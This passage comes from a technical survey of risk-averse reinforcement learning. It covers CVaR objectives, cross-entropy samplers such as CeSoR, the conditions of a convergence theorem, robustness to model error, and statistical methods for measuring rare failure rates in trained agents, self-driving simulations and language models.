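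Mead and colleagues object that the resulting agent's risk aversion is hard to quantify. In the robust version of CVaR at 5%, the adversary can make an outcome at most 20 times as probable. If one road in 1,000 is icy, it can raise the share of icy roads to 2%. An adversary without such a limit can put ice on every road, and the agent may learn to drive at walking pace even on dry roads.

At the extreme, the agent prepares only for the worst case. Greenberg and colleagues note that this gives no useful guidance when some bad outcomes are unavoidable. For example, if a patient will die under any treatment, every policy has the same minimum return.

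A cross-entropy sampler can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose 5% of roads are blocked, so that every agent scores −100 there, and another 5% are icy, where skill makes a difference. At α = 5%, the sampler concentrates on the blocked roads, from which the agent can learn nothing. PAIRED avoids such cases by using regret, the gap between the agent's return and the achievable return. Regret is zero on a blocked road because no agent could do better there, so training shifts to the icy roads.

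In the HalfCheetah experiments, PAIRED scored far below VariBAD. It used the settings from its original paper in a very different kind of environment, so this result doesn't settle whether regret or return is the better guide for choosing training conditions. Regret has no counterpart to α. It measures how much there is to learn from a condition, regardless of how often that condition occurs.

An adversary needs access to the simulator throughout each episode, whereas CeSoR sets the conditions once at the start. Adversarial training can use every episode, but it loses the link between how often events occur in training and how often they occur in reality. This tradeoff is sensible when the danger lies in a particular sequence of events, or when the real distribution is unknown and a precise risk level would mean little.

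### Rare events and the average return

With exact importance weights, the trainer can also change the conditions to maximise the ordinary average return rather than to make the agent cautious. This applies when rare events have a large effect on that average.

Suppose again that one road in 1,000 is icy, and that an icy episode contributes 1,000 units to the policy gradient while a dry one contributes 1. Under real conditions, the average squared contribution, which determines the noise, is about 1,001. The best sampler chooses each condition in proportion to its real probability times the size of its contribution, so it simulates ice in half of all episodes. This reduces the average squared contribution to about 4.

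A cross-entropy sampler aimed at the worst 5% of returns would raise the share of icy episodes only to 2%, even if every icy episode fell in that 5%. The average squared contribution would then be about 51, which is far below 1,001 but nearly 13 times what the best sampler would give. A trainer should therefore select conditions by their effect on the gradient to improve the average, and by return to improve the tail.

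Selecting episodes by low returns can be harmful if the rare event is a good one. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) studies an agent that has to choose a partner for a cooperation game. Only rare encounters can bring a reward, and the agent can collect at most one before time runs out. The worst episodes are those in which no opportunity arises, so a sampler fitted to them would make opportunities even rarer.

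The experiments compared PPO with an evolutionary algorithm that searches directly for good policy parameters, as the cross-entropy optimiser of Mannor and colleagues does. Both did about equally well when every encounter offered an opportunity. As opportunities became rarer, PPO did considerably worse, but the evolutionary algorithm's performance didn't change. Direct search requires no control over the environment, so it is an alternative when the trainer can't make the important events more common. But it becomes harder with more parameters, which limits its use for large neural networks.

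### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on people's preferences between responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. In this setting, the prompt is the context and the response is the agent's own behaviour.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to the last of these stages, using an existing reward model. It defines CVaR in the same way as the CeSoR paper. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the risk-averse objective differently, with a separate tail for each prompt:

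E over prompts [ CVaR_α( reward | prompt ) ]

The choice matters. Suppose that 95% of prompts are easy and always earn a reward of 10. The other 5% are hard and earn 10 in four fifths of responses and −90 in the rest. At a risk level of 1%, three versions of CVaR give very different values:

| Objective | What it averages | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tail for each prompt | The worst 1% of responses to every prompt, easy or hard | 5 |
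| Tail over prompts, as in RoML | All responses to the hardest 1% of prompts | −10 |
| One tail over everything | The worst 1% of all responses | −90 |

The version with a separate tail for each prompt doesn't need a cross-entropy sampler. It averages over prompts in their usual proportions, so sampling hard prompts more often would change the objective unless importance weights corrected for it. Even with exact weights, the sampler would only reduce noise. Soft risk doesn't require control over the prompts and would work with any of the three versions.

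Estimating a separate tail for each prompt also takes many responses. At α = 5%, the model has to generate 40 responses to a prompt to get one that contributes to the standard gradient, because only two fall in the tail and the one at the quantile adds nothing.

A sampler makes more sense for the other two versions because developers choose the training prompts themselves, which gives them the control that CeSoR and RoML require. However, they don't have a natural family of distributions over the prompts. Greenberg and colleagues warn that their sampler has trouble with separate items that have no obvious order or distance between them, and suggest that such items need a meaningful numerical representation.

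A cruder solution is to sort the prompts by topic. If medical questions made up 2% of prompts but 40% of the worst responses, the cross-entropy update would raise their share of prompts to 40% and give each one a weight of 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. Because each weight is a single ratio, however long the response is, this method avoids the degeneracy that Yang and colleagues faced when they changed the probabilities of individual tokens. But the sampler would treat all medical questions alike, and if only a few were dangerous, most of the extra training would go to harmless ones.

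## What is guaranteed about the trained policy?

Greenberg and colleagues prove that CeSoR converges, but their experiments don't meet all the conditions of the proof. Even a policy with the best possible CVaR can cause rare disasters, because CVaR at 5% gives them little weight.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem compares training with an idealised process called gradient flow, in which the policy parameters θ move continuously in the direction of the exact CVaR gradient:

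dθ/dt = Γ( ∇CVaR_α(θ) )

Γ keeps θ inside a bounded region that the trainer fixes beforehand. An equilibrium is a point where the flow stops, and it is asymptotically stable if the flow leads back to it from every nearby point. By the theorem, θ converges with probability one to the set of asymptotically stable equilibria as the number of training steps goes to infinity.

Such an equilibrium is typically a local optimum, where no small change to the policy improves the CVaR. A very different policy may still be much better. In the maze, if every small deviation from the short path worsened the CVaR, an agent that stayed on that path would have converged in the theorem's sense.

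The theorem requires the following:

- Returns vary continuously under every policy.
- The quantile, the CVaR and the logarithm of each action's probability have well-defined, bounded gradients in θ.
- Every sampling distribution φ has the same support as φ0, meaning that it can produce the same contexts.
- The quantile estimate in the gradient is consistent, so it approaches the true α-quantile as the number of episodes grows.
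- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The gradient's bias, multiplied by the step size and added up over all steps, is also finite.

A step size of 1/m at step m satisfies the fifth condition. The sum of the step sizes grows without limit, so θ can travel any distance. The sum of their squares is finite, about 1.64, which lets the noise die down.

Greenberg and colleagues extend GCVaR's O(N^(−1/2)) bias bound to CeSoR, where it applies once the soft risk level α′ has reached α. If the importance weights are exact, the only source of bias is error in the quantile estimate. That estimate uses only the reference episodes, so at ν = 20% its typical error is about √5 ≈ 2.2 times what it would be with a full batch of real episodes, but it shrinks at the same rate.

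This bound doesn't establish the last condition for a fixed batch size. If the bias stays at a constant nonzero value, the sum over all steps m of the bias times 1/m is infinite. Tamar and colleagues suggest batches of (ln m)⁴ episodes, which makes the sum finite. That is about 930 episodes at step 250 and 36,000 at step one million. Greenberg and colleagues used 400 episodes at every step.

The theorem also doesn't give a rate of convergence. For this, Greenberg and colleagues cite an earlier result on policy gradients, which bounds the expected squared size of the gradient by two terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of steps, and the other is proportional to the variance of the gradient estimate divided by αN. But a small gradient doesn't prove that the policy is good, because the gradient is exactly zero at a tail barrier.

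The theorem also does not show that CeSoR produces a better policy than GCVaR. In the theorem, everything before α′ reaches α serves only to choose the starting point for the last phase, and Tamar and colleagues had already proved the same kind of convergence for GCVaR.

### The conditions and the experiments

The theorem requires continuous returns, so it doesn't cover tail barriers, where a large share of episodes have the same return. It therefore excludes the problem that soft risk was designed to solve. In the Guarded Maze, the condition fails even after successful training, because an episode on the long path returns 16 minus the number of steps, which is always a whole number. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't hold for discrete rewards. They prove that GCVaR almost never escapes a wide barrier, but the evidence that CeSoR gets past one is experimental.

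A guard probability of 1 in the sampler violates the equal-support condition for the importance weights. Even with equal support, the variance of the weights can be infinite. This would happen in the maze if the sampler's mean payment fell to 16 (half the real mean) or less, although each weight would still be finite.

CeSoR clips the weights, which removes the infinite variance, but the proof relies on exact weights. Clipping introduces a bias that larger batches don't reduce. The bias disappears only if the exact weights stay within the clipping limits, as they do in the maze once the sampler has returned to φ0.

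Another gap is the number of reference episodes, which differs between the three tasks:

| Task | α | ν | Reference episodes per batch | Expected number in the worst α share | Steps after α′ reaches α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze | 5% | 20% | 80 | 4 | 50 of 250 |
| Driving Game | 1% | 20% | 80 | 0.8 | 100 of 500 |
| Server allocation | 1% | 50% | 200 | 2 | 20 of 100 |

In the Driving Game, 45% of batches contain no reference episode from the worst 1%. In nine batches out of ten, the share of real episodes below the estimated quantile is between 0.06% and 3.7%. For the servers, the range is about 0.2% to 2.4%. A consistent estimate becomes accurate with enough episodes, but 80 are too few at α = 1%.

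Greenberg and colleagues also trained with Adam, which adds momentum that the theorem's update doesn't include. They stopped after a few dozen steps at the final risk level.

Finally, the tested agent follows a different policy from the trained one. During training, the agent chooses actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, and the theorem is about this randomised policy. In validation and testing, the agent always takes the most probable action, which can change its CVaR a lot. Suppose the agent in the maze chooses between the short path, which takes about 10 steps, and the long one, which takes about 20. If it takes the short path 49% of the time, its CVaR at 5% in training is about −48. At 51%, the CVaR is about −49. But in testing, the first agent always takes the long path and gets a return of about −4, while the second always takes the short path and has a CVaR of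 about −70.

To guard against this, Greenberg and colleagues ran validation episodes every ten steps, with the agent taking its most probable actions, and kept the policy with the best score. This is a sensible way to choose a policy, but the chosen policy needn't be close to the limit that the theorem describes.

### CVaR as a worst-case mean

Suppose training did find the policy with the best CVaR. Part of what this would guarantee follows from another way of writing the measure:

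CVaR_α(R) = the minimum of E[ξR], over all ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

This is the robust problem mentioned earlier, and ξ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome. At α = 5%, the adversary can make the worst 5% of outcomes 20 times as probable. This brings their total probability to 100%, so the mean becomes the average over those outcomes.

This form also handles ties correctly. For policy A from earlier, which returns −500 in 1% of episodes and −100 in 4%, the simpler formula would still give −180 at α = 3%. The adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 33.3, so it puts one third of the probability on −500 and two thirds on −100. This gives −233, the correct average over the worst 3%.

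A trainer can use this as a guarantee. If a policy's 5% CVaR is −16, its mean return is at least −16 under any change of conditions that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as before.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to sequential decisions. An adversary can multiply the probability of each state transition by a factor, but the product of these factors over any complete episode cannot exceed 1/α. The adversary can use the full factor of 1/α on one transition or spread it over several.

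In the Driving Game, α is 1% and the budget is 100. The leading car makes an emergency stop in 3.9% of episodes, so the adversary can cause one in every episode by making such episodes about 25 times as probable. Two or more stops occur in only 0.074% of episodes, which the adversary can raise to at most 7.4%. If the budget were renewed at every step, as in some other robust methods, the adversary could raise the probability of braking from 0.2% to 20% at each of the 20 actions, for an average of four emergency stops per episode. An agent trained against that adversary would probably stay much too far behind the leading car.

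The proof needs an adversary that can use the whole history, although Chow and colleagues write each change as depending only on the current and previous states. For example, if a fair coin is flipped three times and each head adds one point of loss, the worst half of the outcomes, those with at least two heads, has an average loss of 2.25 points. To produce this average, the adversary must guarantee heads on the third flip after tails then heads, but leave it fair after two heads. An adversary that sees only the latest flip can't tell these cases apart, so it does less damage. CVaR still gives a valid guarantee against this weaker adversary, but the guarantee is more conservative than necessary.

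Chow and colleagues also tested robustness on a simulated map with 80 obstacles. They computed one route for a risk-neutral agent and one for a CVaR agent with α = 11%, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half. In 400 runs on the altered maps, the risk-neutral agent failed more than 120 times and the CVaR agent five times. Among successful runs, the CVaR agent's average cost was 4% higher, which corresponds to roughly a fifth more moves because the calculation discounts later steps.

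The theorem doesn't explain this encouraging result, because a free cell on the original map contains an obstacle with probability zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The CVaR agent probably did well because it had learned to keep its distance from obstacles, which also helps when they move.

### The weight of a catastrophe

Consider a cautious policy that always returns 10 and a risky one that returns 15, except that in one episode in 10,000 a catastrophe costs it 1,000 points. The adversary can make the catastrophe 20 times as probable, so the risky policy's CVaR at 5% is

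15 − 20 × 10⁻⁴ × 1,000 = 15 − 2 = 13

This is still better than 10, so an agent that perfectly maximises CVaR at 5% would choose the risky policy and cause about 100 catastrophes in a million episodes.

In general, if an event has a probability p no greater than α and takes L points off an otherwise constant return, it lowers the CVaR by pL/α. A lower risk level gives the catastrophe more weight but requires more episodes:

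| Risk level α | Reduction in CVaR | Ordinary episodes needed for 20 in the worst α share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 400 |
| 1% | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 200,000 |

The trainer could instead raise the penalty for the catastrophe from 1,000 points to 5,000. The catastrophe would then lower the CVaR at 5% by 10, and the agent would prefer the cautious policy. But the agent can learn this only from episodes that contain the catastrophe, and only about 4% of ordinary batches of 400 episodes would include one.

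CVaR does limit the probability of a catastrophe if returns have a known maximum. Let M be the highest possible return and −K the return in a catastrophe. The average over the worst α share can't exceed what it would be if all its other episodes returned M. Therefore

p ≤ α (M − CVaR_α) / (M + K)

For the risky policy, this gives 0.05 × (15 − 13) / (15 + 985) = 10⁻⁴, exactly the true probability. Guaranteeing a probability of at most one in a million, however, would require a CVaR within 0.02 of the maximum. Ordinary variation makes that practically impossible, since in the maze a single extra step lowers the return by one point.

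### When the real conditions differ

All of this assumes that φ0 describes reality. Suppose instead that some contexts are really more common than the trainer believes, but none by more than a factor k, and that the simulator is otherwise correct. The robust form shows how much caution this requires. An adversary that can multiply the real probabilities by 1/α can multiply the modelled ones by at most k/α, so

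real CVaR at α ≥ modelled CVaR at α/k

Suppose the model of the maze has guards in 20% of episodes, but they are really present in 40%, so the factor k is 2. The worst 5% of crossings then lose an average of 98.5 points instead of 76, the same average as the model's worst 2.5%. A trainer who suspects an error of this size can therefore train at half the risk level.

This works only if k is finite. If the mean payment is really 40 instead of 32, the ratio between the real and modelled densities grows without limit as the payment increases, so no risk level gives a guarantee. The damage may still be moderate. In this case, the worst 5% of crossings would cost 95.5 points on average.

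The factor can be large even when the trainer knows how common each event is. The Driving Game treats the leader's actions as independent, so two emergency stops in one episode are very rare. If, in real driving, half of the episodes with an emergency stop contained a second one, episodes with two stops would be about 26 times as common as in the model. The agent would then have to train at a risk level of 0.04% or less to guarantee a CVaR at 1%.

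*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) studies this combination of risk and uncertainty about the model. When the adversary's budget is fixed, the problem reduces to ordinary risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, so existing algorithms can solve it. The paper proposes a new risk measure, NCVaR, for the harder case in which the uncertainty depends on the agent's decisions. Driving could be such a case, because other drivers may react to a car that keeps an unusually large distance.

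No value of k helps with a context that the model leaves out altogether. For example, the leading car in the Driving Game never reverses, so neither the sampler nor the reference episodes can show how the agent would respond to a reversing car. The CVaR is the same whether the agent would handle one well or drive into it.

### Policies that need a memory

A policy that uses only the current state can be optimal for the mean return, but optimizing CVaR may also require the running total of rewards. Return capping therefore gives the agent this total.

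Take an episode in two parts. Luck alone decides the first part, which returns −10 or +10 with equal probability. In the second part, the agent can stop or accept a bet that wins 8 points with a probability of 90% and loses 40 otherwise. Let α be 50%:

| After −10 | After +10 | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | −10 |
| Bet | Bet | −9.6 |
| Bet | Stop | −6.8 |
| Stop | Bet | −12 |

The best agent bets only after a bad start. An agent without memory has to treat both starts alike, and it can do no better than −9.6, even if it is allowed to choose at random.

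The reason follows from a third way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_α(R) = the maximum over s of { s − (1/α) E[max(s − R, 0)] }

The best threshold s is the α-quantile of the returns. For a fixed s, the agent must minimise its average shortfall below s. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) shows that this is an ordinary decision problem if the agent observes both its current state and the remaining threshold. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward from the remaining threshold and, if returns are discounted, divides the result by the discount factor.

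In the example, the best policy has a threshold of −2. After a return of −10, stopping leaves the agent 8 points below the threshold, while betting has an average shortfall of 4.8, so the agent should bet. After a return of +10, the agent can lose 12 points before it falls below the threshold. Stopping then has no shortfall, while betting has an average shortfall of 2.8, so the agent should stop.

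This dependence on the past makes CVaR awkward to use with many standard algorithms. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the principle behind the usual Bellman equations fails for CVaR. These equations work backwards from the end and assume that a good plan stays good from every later state. Bäuerle and Ott give a small example in which two policies that depend only on the current state both have the best CVaR at the start, but only one is still optimal a step later.

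The CeSoR agents have no record of past rewards. In the maze, the agent's only input is its position, so its actions can't depend on whether it has used up the 32 steps that carry a one-point penalty, after which a detour carries none. Tamar and colleagues also used a policy without this information in Tetris and still got sensible behaviour, so leaving it out may often do little harm. But the convergence theorem compares a policy only with others that the same network can represent, and training can't find a better policy if that policy requires memory.

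### Worst-case objectives and chance constraints

A trainer who finds CVaR too lenient can maximise the lowest possible return instead. Bäuerle and Ott point out that CVaR approaches this worst-case objective as the share of outcomes it averages over shrinks to zero. Another option is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of returns below some level x:

maximise E[R], subject to P(R < x) ≤ ε

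The criteria judge the cautious and risky policies from the catastrophe example differently:

| Criterion | Cautious policy | Risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 10 | 14.9 | Risky |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 13 | Risky |
| CVaR at 0.01% | 10 | −985 | Cautious |
| Lowest return | 10 | −985 | Cautious |
| Mean, with at most 0.001% of returns below 0 | 10 | Not allowed | Cautious |

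The worst-case objective ignores probability, so a catastrophe that happens once in a trillion episodes counts as much as one that happens every day. It also can't rank policies in the Guarded Maze, because they all have an infinitely bad worst case. The random error in each movement has a normal distribution, so there is always a tiny chance that it carries the agent into the guarded zone, where the payment has no upper limit.

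A chance constraint does not account for how bad a failure is. If the risky policy's catastrophe cost a million points, the policy would still satisfy or violate the constraint exactly as before. Bäuerle and Ott show a related problem with quantiles. One action costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another always costs 0.5. The gamble has the lower median cost, 0, but its average cost over the worst half of outcomes is 2, so the certain cost of 0.5 is better by that measure.

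A lower bound on CVaR also implies a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a low return. The α-quantile is never lower than the CVaR, so if the CVaR at 5% is at least x, no more than 5% of returns are below x. A trainer who wants to limit both the probability and the severity of failures can therefore maximise the mean return while requiring a minimum CVaR at a low enough α. Tamar and colleagues note that their gradient can also be used for this constrained problem, by adding a penalty whenever the CVaR is too low.

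Each of these limits is hard to train for when the permitted failure rate is small, because most ordinary batches then contain no failure to learn from. With a chance constraint, however, the threshold x stays fixed while the agent learns, so a cross-entropy sampler could target returns below x without estimating a new quantile for every batch.

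## How can the trained agent's failure rate be measured?

A limit on an agent's failure rate is only useful if someone can check whether the agent stays below it. A good CVaR isn't enough to confirm this, since failures may make up only a tiny part of the worst 5% of outcomes. The training record can't supply the failure rate either, even though it contains a large number of episodes, many of them under dangerous conditions.

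### Why the training record misleads

The policy changes after every batch, so a failure rate averaged over training doesn't describe any single agent. Averaging over only the last few batches doesn't solve this, because an agent can become less reliable as it trains. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested 50 versions of a simulated humanoid robot, saved during training, for 160,000 episodes each. Later versions were not consistently safer than earlier ones.

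The agent may also act differently during training than after it. In a driving task, Uesato and colleagues roughly halved the failure probability by having the trained agent always take its most probable action, instead of choosing at random as it had in training.

Clipping the weights distorts the record further. In CeSoR's Driving Game, for example, clipping doubles the weight of an episode with one emergency stop. If all collisions happened in such episodes, the collision rate estimated from the weighted training data would be twice the true rate. Clipping also reduces the largest weights, which can make the estimated failure rate too low.

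Finally, the trainer keeps the version with the best validation score, and that score is partly luck. Suppose training produces 25 versions that each fail once in 1,000 episodes on average, and the trainer validates each one on 1,000 episodes. Each version has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so about nine of them will show none. The trainer picks one of these and measures a failure rate of zero.

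### The plain test

The simplest sound test is to fix the agent and run n new, independent episodes under the real distribution of conditions. If none fails, the tester can still calculate an upper limit. An agent with failure probability p has a clean run with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Set this to 5% and solve for p:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be below 10⁻⁴, the agent must complete about 30,000 episodes without a failure. An agent whose true rate is 10⁻⁴ or higher passes this test at most one time in 20.

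A safe agent can also fail the test. Even if its true rate is 10⁻⁵, ten times better than the claim, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 episodes. A tester can allow for this by planning a longer test:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Episodes needed for a claim of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

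The tester has to choose the number of episodes beforehand. Retraining the agent after a failed test and testing it again also weakens the result. If four successive versions all have a true rate of 10⁻⁴, there is a 19% chance that at least one passes.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles. They put the necessary test drive at 100 million miles or more. By the formula above, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash, since a car that crashes exactly once per 100 million miles still has a 37% chance of completing the shorter test. (They also write that an agent has a better than even chance of surviving 2/p episodes without a failure, but their own formula gives e⁻², or about 14%.)

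Physical tests usually have far too few episodes to support such claims. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* considers a budget of 50 episodes on a real robot. Fifty episodes without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, which is more than 160 times the Go2 robot's baseline rate.

### Testing with a new cross-entropy sampler

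A claim of 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million clean episodes. The cross-entropy method can reduce the number, provided that the tester keeps the search for failures separate from the measurement:

1. Choose the final policy, then freeze its parameters and its rule for choosing actions.
2. Define what counts as a failure, and choose a score that shows how close an episode came to one.
3. Fit a new sampler to the frozen agent, raising the difficulty in steps until failures are common.
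4. Freeze the sampler and draw N₁ fresh episodes, with a share ε from the real distribution φ0 and the rest from the sampler.
5. Give each failure the unclipped weight w = f(C; φ0) / (ε f(C; φ0) + (1−ε) f(C; φ)).
6. Report the estimate with an interval, the number of failures, the largest weight and the total number of episodes, including those from step 3.

The last sampler from training can't replace step 3. CeSoR fits it to the worst 5% of returns, so it may hardly ever produce a failure that happens once in 100,000 episodes. The sampler and the training episodes can still serve as starting points, as long as neither enters the final estimate.

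For the interval, give every episode the value w if it failed and 0 if it didn't, and let s be the standard deviation of these values. The usual 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × s/√N₁

In the icy-road example, 100,000 episodes with ice in half of them give an interval of about 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This interval is reliable only if the sampler has found every important kind of failure.

If that assumption is wrong and the sampler never produces some kind of failure, only the episodes from φ0 could reveal it. With ε = 10%, those are 10,000 of the 100,000 episodes. If none of them does, the 3/n rule limits the probability of that kind of failure to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 30 times the estimate. To rule out a hidden failure rate above 10⁻⁵, the tester would need 300,000 episodes from φ0. The cross-entropy method can measure known kinds of failure precisely, but without further assumptions, only plain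 sampling can limit the probability of the rest, so a careful tester would report both the estimate and that limit.

### A self-driving system on a simulated highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete driving systems. Their simulator reproduces about two kilometres of a Californian highway and generates the camera images and laser measurements that the car would receive. It treats the driving system as a black box. They tested one system that steers mainly by laser measurements and one that relies on camera images.

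Five other cars share the road. O'Kelly and colleagues modelled their drivers using imitation learning on videos of real highway traffic. One neural network produces driving behaviour, and another is trained to distinguish it from the recorded human driving. They trained several such models and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer of the network. Each simulated episode uses a new set of weights drawn from this distribution, which slightly changes the driving style. The starting positions, directions and speeds come from Beta distributions.

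Time to collision is how soon the car would hit something if nobody changed course. An episode's score is its shortest time to collision, and the episode counts as a failure if that score is below a threshold. Because the score also distinguishes near misses from safe drives, the algorithm can lower the threshold gradually.

The sampler consists of Beta and normal distributions, which are both exponential families. Its update therefore matches averages, as in the standard method, but gives the newly fitted averages a weight of 80% and the previous ones 20%. O'Kelly and colleagues also let the mean of each network weight move by no more than 0.01 and kept the Beta parameters between 1.5 and 7. These limits keep the traffic realistic and the importance weights manageable.

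For the laser-based system, they fitted the sampler with an elite fraction of 1% and then drew 100,000 fresh episodes. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous episodes per million, with standard errors:

| Time to collision at most | Cross-entropy, 100,000 episodes | Crude Monte Carlo, 100,000 episodes | Crude Monte Carlo, 1.3 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 14 | 12 ± 3 |
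| 0.15 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 | 81 ± 8 |
| 0.19 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| 0.20 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,860 ± 38 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over crude Monte Carlo, but this range describes how many more dangerous episodes the sampler produced, not the gain in precision. In the table, the variance falls by a factor of about 4 at a threshold of 0.15 and does not fall at 0.20, where the event is no longer very rare.

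The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 episodes used to fit the sampler (100 rounds of 5,000). Using all 600,000 episodes for crude Monte Carlo would have given a standard error at 0.14 of about 4.5 per million instead of 9. The camera-based system needed only 20,000 episodes for the fit and 50,000 for the estimate. At the strictest threshold, the variance was about one sixth of that from 50,000 crude episodes, so the method was more efficient than crude Monte Carlo even with the fitting included.

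In seven of the eight comparisons for the two systems, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the best crude estimate. Two of the gaps were about 2.5 standard errors. The comparisons at different thresholds use the same episodes, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate tests. Still, one would expect low estimates like these if the sampler seldom reached some dangerous conditions.

The limits on the Beta distributions may have contributed. The real starting conditions follow Beta distributions with both parameters equal to 2. If the sampler raises a parameter to 4 or more, it produces values near one edge of the range so rarely that any failures there make the estimate's variance infinite. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the fitted starting conditions had half the original variance, and no Beta distribution within their limits has a variance that low unless at least one parameter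 exceeds 4. Whether this affected the estimates depends on how many dangerous episodes start near the edges.

The fitted sampler also showed what endangers the car. It boxed the car in with other vehicles and made those behind it 20% faster. But many of the most extreme cases were sideswipes, because the simulator measures the time to collision from the centre of the car and stops at the first contact. An obstacle touching the car's side is closer to its centre than one touching its front. The estimates are therefore probabilities of a very short time to collision, and don't count every crash.

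### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues studied agents whose tests were scored only as success or failure. One drives a simulated racing car and fails if it hits a wall, and the other controls the humanoid robot and fails if it falls. After about 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes.

They didn't try the cross-entropy method. They argue that without a graded score, it would need far more than 300,000 episodes to collect enough failures for a good fit. That is true if the only signal is whether the robot fell, but their simulator records a fall when the robot's head drops below a certain height. The lowest head height in each episode would have been a graded score and might have made the method workable.

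Another approach uses failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. A neural network learns to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. The tester then uses the network to estimate the final agent's probability of failure.

The network's predictions only need to be accurate relative to one another. If it overestimates every failure probability by a factor of ten, the sampling distribution stays the same. But the method depends on the final agent failing under starting conditions similar to those under which earlier agents failed. If the final agent has developed a new weakness, the network may assign a low failure probability to the conditions that expose it.

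To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 starting conditions for the car, or 10,000 for the robot, and runs the agent only in the one that looks most dangerous. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws conditions from the real distribution and accepts each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. This is the square-root rule for randomness that the analyst can't control. Importance weights then correct the estimate for this selection. Rejected conditions take almost no time because the agent never runs in them.

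| Task | Episodes to find one failure, random / guided | Episodes to estimate the rate, random / guided |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 / 5 | 11,000 / 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 / 33 | 510,000 / 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents, with median speed-ups of 198 and 3,100 times. For estimates within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of runs, the speed-ups were about 14 and 34 times. In the humanoid task, finding a failure took an expected 77 hours with random testing and six minutes with guided testing, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

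### Finding a failure and estimating how often it occurs

In the same two tasks, estimating the failure rate took 150 to 450 times as many guided episodes as finding one failure. An estimate takes more episodes because it has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, in the right proportions, while a search can stop at the first failure and may concentrate on a single weakness.

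A search that finds a failure shows that p is greater than zero and gives the developer something to repair. It doesn't show how large p is, because the search could succeed just as quickly whether the dangerous condition occurs once a day or once a century. O'Kelly and colleagues make this objection to methods that look for any crash. Their sampler can rank the crashes it finds by how likely they are in real traffic, so developers know which to address first.

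A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. Uesato and colleagues tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of them but still failed from other starting conditions. If 30,000 episodes drawn from the real distribution contain no failures, they give an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate. When a search algorithm chooses the episodes, the same result gives no bound unless the tester knows how the algorithm chose them.

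### Validation work since 2025

Recent work has improved the sampler, the interval and the agent. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* gives a better way to fit several failure regions in step 3, but its tests include no learned agents.

The Go2 evaluation draws some episodes from the original distribution so that every possible failure can still be sampled. If a test changes only the robot's starting state, each episode needs a single importance weight. If the tester intervenes at every step, the weight is a product over all steps and can degenerate in long episodes.

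The usual formula for the interval is reliable only for large samples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) presents a method with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. The method also examines which parts of the failure region the samples have reached, rather than only individual failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent so that its results on a few tasks accurately forecast its worst performance on many. This would reduce the amount of testing needed, but a predictable agent can still be unsafe.

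### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a language model produces a particular token when its input is random and it always gives its most probable answer. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. In their tests, importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both beat plain sampling.

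*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that this comparison adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero because it found no input that triggered the token. Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of splitting, like subset simulation, applied to the activations. It mostly avoids zero estimates but depends on an approximate model of the activations, and they describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certification. Both groups tested only small models with one to four layers.

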